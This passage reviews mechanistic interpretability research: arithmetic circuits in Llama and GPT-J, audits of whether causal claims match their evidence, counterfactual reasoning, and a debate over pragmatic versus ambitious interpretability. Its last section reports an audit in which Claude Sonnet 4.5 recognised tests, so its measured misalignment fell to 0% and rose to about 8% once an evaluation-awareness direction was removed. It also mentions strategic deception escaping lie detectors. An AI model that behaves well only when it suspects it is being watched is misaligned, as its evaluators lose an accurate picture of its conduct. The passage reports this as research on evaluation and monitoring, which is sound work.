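Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 as a rule, Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as part of a wave with period 10, and an attribution graph would show it as part of the last-digit route. Ameisen and colleagues say that their findings broadly agree with the bag-of-heuristics account and complement the helix account. They also found features that waves don't describe well, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, so the helix account is probably incomplete.

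The accounts differ more seriously over whether the rules are independent. If all the neurons read from and write to a shared set of circles, changing the position on those circles should change the answer predictably, even on tasks that weren't used to find them. There would be little reason to expect this if the network had memorised a loose collection of rules.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model seems to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, rather than add modulo 12, even though it stores months in a circle.

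Distributed alignment search located both inputs just before the MLP in layer 18, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 95%, and the answer after it. Feucht and colleagues then patched the result of a months question into an ordinary sum. Patching from two questions whose answer is March, one with a total of 3 and the other 15, made the model output different numbers. Modular addition would have reduced both totals to 3. The patch produced the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and never produced a month.

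They also trained linear probes to read circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 from ordinary sums, and used the probes to steer the model on the other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering generally produced the intended answer, but it required amplifying the circles tenfold, so these features may not control the answer by themselves.

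Setting just 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. Individually, many resemble the rules described by Nikankin and colleagues. For example, in the hours task, part of one neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five. But the outputs of each group add up to a vector whose angle encodes the total, as expected from the helix account.

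This is the best evidence so far that the rules and the circles describe the same mechanism at different levels, at least in one layer of one model. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms working alongside this one. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which tested rival high-level models on a related task, notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one language model and that its methods cannot single out one algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes a similar philosophical point, that the phrase "the addition circuit" suggests one self-contained mechanism where researchers find several interacting ones.

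How the model combines the two inputs, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, is also clearer in Llama than in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two quantities. In the tasks about months, days and hours, one quantity depends on one input and the second on the other input in about 17 of the 28 neurons, so Llama can do the multiplication that a Clock needs. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model combines the inputs this way, but on ordinary sums both quantities depend on both inputs in all 28 neurons. GPT-J's neurons have no such multiplication, so even if the two models use the same circles, they may combine them differently.

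## Matching the wording of a claim to its evidence

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* makes a claim about an algorithm in its title, but its experiments support a narrower claim because they left one step of that algorithm unexplained. Two position papers from 2026 tried to measure how often claims go beyond their evidence in this way, and each proposed a way to avoid it.

### Pearl's three levels

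*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's classification of questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first level, association, is about whether A and B vary together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether B would have been different in a particular past case if A had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level.

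Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a language model that refuses harmful requests. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer, and let $y$ record whether the model refuses or complies.

1. **Association.** A researcher finds that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, so the activations help to predict refusal. This supports "refusal is decodable from this layer". It doesn't support "the model represents refusal here", because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.
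2. **Intervention.** The researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h = \tilde h))$ with the ordinary rate of refusal. This supports "intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions". It doesn't establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).
3. **Counterfactual.** The researcher takes one prompt $x_0$ on which a jailbreak succeeded and looks for a value $\tilde h$ that would have made the model refuse, written $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$. A positive answer supports a statement about that run and no other.

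A claim can also go beyond its evidence even if it is only about components or circuits, not algorithms. For example, a patching experiment may show that one circuit can produce a behaviour without ruling out that other circuits can too. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap.

### An audit that depends on verbs

To estimate how often wording exceeds evidence, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers. They scored each claim twice, once for the highest level its method can support and once for the level its wording suggests. They based the second score mainly on verbs, counting "predicts" and "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" as the third level. If a paper trains a classifier on activations, which supports only association, and concludes that the model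 "encodes" a concept, the claim is two levels above its evidence.

Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) were worded above the level of their method, 76 by one level and 23 by two. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the mismatch.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main scores under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus, then repeated the scoring from a fixed prompt. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. The wording score was below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of claims.

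Joshi and colleagues give 47–54% as the plausible range for the share of claims with a gap, depending on how one treats conventional phrases. The results vary much more between coders. One model found a gap in 34% of claims and another in 66%, and Opus's own figure dropped from 53.5% to 41.9% when it worked from the fixed prompt. The audit therefore can't support an estimate much more precise than "roughly half."

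The audit's third level also covers more than Pearl's. In the refusal example, third-level evidence supports a statement about one run, but the scoring guide also puts "encodes" at the third level. "The model encodes agreement in this subspace" is a general claim about a representation, and rerunning a single prompt could not establish it. The paper is also inconsistent here, because its checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" under association. The guide also counts "the circuit" as a gap between levels, though another appendix explains that uniqueness is a separate problem from levels.

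The audit measures how many claims a reader could take more strongly than the evidence allows. Joshi and colleagues describe it in similar terms and warn against citing it as proof that the findings are unreliable. A paper that refers to "the circuit" in its abstract gets the same score whether or not its discussion acknowledges that other circuits may exist. The audit also recorded a gap between claim and evidence in one of the calibration papers for "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, although several groups had independently replicated the result.

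### Stating the assumptions

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checks whether papers state the conditions their causal conclusions depend on, rather than whether they use strong verbs. Economists often cannot run the experiment they want, so by convention they say early in a paper what must be true for their data to reveal a cause. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit accounts for every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

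They argue that papers should include such a statement but tend to report a good score instead. For example, a large patching effect doesn't test the second assumption, because the effect may flow through the dormant pathway.

In a first audit, one coder assessed ten papers, including their main texts. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of these assumptions. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show whether the main text has such a section. The evidence about main texts therefore comes from the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu did not select at random.

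The two coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the abstracts may just contain too little to judge. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how one resolves the disagreements.

A paper can also test an assumption without calling it an assumption. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues did not state the assumption that their circuit exhausts all causal pathways, and Lin and Liu record no test that could have falsified Wang and colleagues' claim. But Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion tests something very close to this assumption, and they reported that their circuit failed it under the greedy search.

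The proposed disclosure rule has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of the finding that would count against it.
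5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Applying the rule to the IOI circuit would organize scattered results into a short argument. The first assumption is that the 26 heads include every pathway for the task. The greedy search results contradict this assumption and so undermine the claim that the circuit is the whole mechanism, though the claim about how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers still holds.

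Lin and Liu expect some researchers to object that the field is engineering rather than causal science. They answer that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They also accept that the sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers check whether the assumptions come with real tests.

The rule would work better if the list of assumptions varied with the claim. A statement about the average effect of one patch is true whether or not the patch opened a dormant pathway, because it only describes what happened. A researcher who goes on to say that the component carries the signal in ordinary runs has to assume that the patch did not open such a pathway.

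### Necessity on a single input

Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a third-level claim. A set of components $S$ is necessary on an input $x_0$ if the output would have been different without it:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

They hold that activation patching does not establish such claims, and that counterfactuals about networks are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". The second claim is surprising, since anyone with the weights can set $h_S$ to zero and rerun the network on $x_0$.

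Joshi and colleagues base their reasoning on Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have written if layer 5's activations had come from "The Colosseum is in". The first step, abduction, infers the unobserved factors behind the original run. The second replaces layer 5's activations. The third works out the result with the unobserved factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that patching performs only the second step and lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

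Abduction is the hard step when the subject is a person. After a patient takes a drug and recovers, doctors can't restore the illness and withhold the drug, so they have to estimate what else was true of that patient. A network's calculation has no such hidden factors. McGrath and colleagues treat it as a causal model in which the external conditions fix every internal value, and here those conditions are the input, which we know. Abduction is therefore trivial, and patching the network and rerunning it completes the other two steps. For logits, two runs are enough to decide whether the inequality holds.

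Hidden factors do appear when a model generates text by sampling. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that the network computes its logits deterministically, and all the randomness comes from choosing a token from them. A true counterfactual keeps that randomness the same.

Suppose a network gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 50% each, and after an ablation gives "Mary" and "them" 50% each. A sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the words in a fixed order, in proportion to their probabilities, then draws a random number to pick one. If the order is Mary, John, them, an output of "Mary" means the number was below 0.5, and the same number still gives "Mary" after the ablation. If the order is John, Mary, them, an output of "Mary" means the number was above 0.5, and the same number gives "them" after the ablation.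 The two samplers produce each word equally often, both before and after the ablation, so counting outputs can't distinguish them, but they imply opposite answers about whether an output of "Mary" would have stayed the same under the ablation.

Ravfogel and colleagues model sampling as adding random noise to each logit and picking the highest total. They defend this choice by precedent and simplicity, but do not prove that it gives the only answer. A researcher who saved the random seed and the sampling code can rerun the code with that seed instead of choosing a model. Without the seed, the researcher has to infer the noise from the text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the text does not determine the noise uniquely, so the counterfactual text is uncertain too.

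Joshi and colleagues are therefore right to call necessity on one input a counterfactual. For logits, this counterfactual is easy to check, but the result is harder to interpret.

Whether a component is necessary depends on what "without $S$" means. In the earlier adding network with a backup, setting the component $s$ to zero left the answer unchanged, while replacing its value with one from another input changed the answer. Both reruns are exact, but $s$ is necessary only in the second. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) notes that researchers generally consider zero a poor choice unless it is the component's default value. The result also depends on which other components may respond to the change. Joshi and colleagues rightly insist on saying what is held fixed, but this is a choice for the experimenter to report, not a hidden fact about the network.

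A component that fails the test may still play a causal role, and Mueller gives two reasons. First, two causes may each be enough alone, as in an OR gate. Second, dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

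Mueller found a case of this kind in how Pythia 70M continues numbered lists. An earlier study had traced the behaviour to a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but had found nothing that fed into it. That study kept only features that affected the final answer. Mueller instead measured effects on the layer 3 feature itself and found a chain of features, first for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Measuring only effects on the network's answer would have missed these steps.

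Finally, a rerun does not show what the changed activations represented. It can determine exactly whether the model would have refused if these numbers had been different. But to determine whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, someone must first show which activations represent that recognition. This second kind of counterfactual does need a high-level model and an alignment, and here the caution of Joshi and colleagues is justified.

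### Six forms of claim

The table sets out common forms of claim in order of increasing strength. Each claim also has to name its model, inputs and metric.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "This component affects the answer" | The answer changes after a stated replacement, with a statement of which other parts could respond | The same replacement has no effect on new inputs of the same kind |
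| "This path carries the repeated name" | Patching only this path, between inputs that differ only in the repeated name, changes the answer | The patch has no effect when the name differs, or an equal effect when only something else differs |
| "This circuit suffices" | The circuit matches the full network input by input under a stated ablation | The circuit gives different answers on inputs that the claim covers |
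| "This is the circuit" | The circuit suffices, passes completeness tests, and a search for alternatives finds none | A second circuit with few of the same edges passes the same tests |
| "This variable is represented here" | Swaps give the predicted answers on new values, under a restricted alignment that fails in a control network | A swap between inputs that share the variable's value changes the answer |
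| "The network runs this algorithm" | Swaps of every variable, alone and together, give the predicted answers where rival algorithms predict others | A swap gives an answer that the algorithm rules out, or a rival predicts the swaps better |

One failure refutes a claim that a description is exact. Most published claims are approximate, so they need a threshold, and readers have more reason to trust a threshold that the researcher set before running the test. The claims in the last two rows also require a particular alignment, so a failed search for a variable, such as the carry in addition, doesn't refute either claim.

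Strong wording can often be repaired by describing the experiment. The scoring guide of Joshi and colleagues includes "These heads perform the IOI task" as an example of third-level wording. The evidence for the 26-head circuit supports this sentence:

> On sentences from 15 templates, GPT-2 small keeps 87% of its mean logit difference when these 26 heads run normally only at their assigned positions and every other head output is replaced with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The MLPs run normally.

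The revision is much longer, but it mentions the MLPs, which the task also needs, and it doesn't imply that no other heads could do the same job.

The title about trigonometry needs a different repair, because the problem is a missing step in the algorithm. A version that fits the evidence for one of the models would be:

GPT-J represents numbers from 0 to 99 in a form close to a helix. A fitted helix for the first number has up to 86% of the effect of the real activation. Experiments have not isolated how the model combines two helices.

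This keeps the high-level variables and drops the rule that connects them.

### When control is enough

Some researchers think the field should worry less about such claims. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now measures its progress by performance on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. One reason for the change was that self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.

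Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector for this awareness, which is a direction in the model's activations. When they subtracted the vector, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind concludes that the researchers could fix the evaluation with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and notes that more elaborate methods did no better.

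Showing control isn't enough in this example, however, because the aim was to measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility and considers it unlikely. Ruling it out requires evidence about what the direction represents (the fifth claim in the table), but doesn't require identifying an algorithm.

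The pragmatic view allows such evidence, because correctly predicting the effect of an intervention can itself be a proxy task. For instance, if a single direction mediates refusal, removing that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests. Google DeepMind also warns against trusting a proxy too far. A lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

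Leo Gao (2025) replied with a defence of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He argues first that looking inside a model can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, such as whether or not the model is scheming. Second, someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, like a person who repairs software by switching settings until the error disappears. Joshi and colleagues put the second argument in causal terms, saying that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations under which the model would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal.

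These arguments show why understanding would be valuable, but not that researchers can achieve it. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics available, and takes this as a sign that there is plenty of measurable progress to make. A reader commenting on the essay objects that answering even one question about a network perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns the answer.

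The disagreement is easier to settle for particular uses than for the field as a whole. A monitor that flags dangerous requests needs only an association that still holds on the requests people actually send. Steering or editing a model needs an intervention that works on the relevant inputs and does little damage elsewhere. It doesn't require knowing where the model stores the information, since edits have succeeded in layers where tracing had not located the fact. Mueller similarly suggests that components with a direct effect on the output may be enough for editing or pruning, while predicting how a model will generalise also requires some of the intermediate steps.

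Someone who wants to predict a model's answers on unfamiliar kinds of input, or explain why it gave the answer it did, needs to know its algorithm. Assurances of safety can require even more, because saying that a network has no other route to a harmful answer is a claim about the entire network. To block one such route, a developer needs only a means of control and a test that it works.
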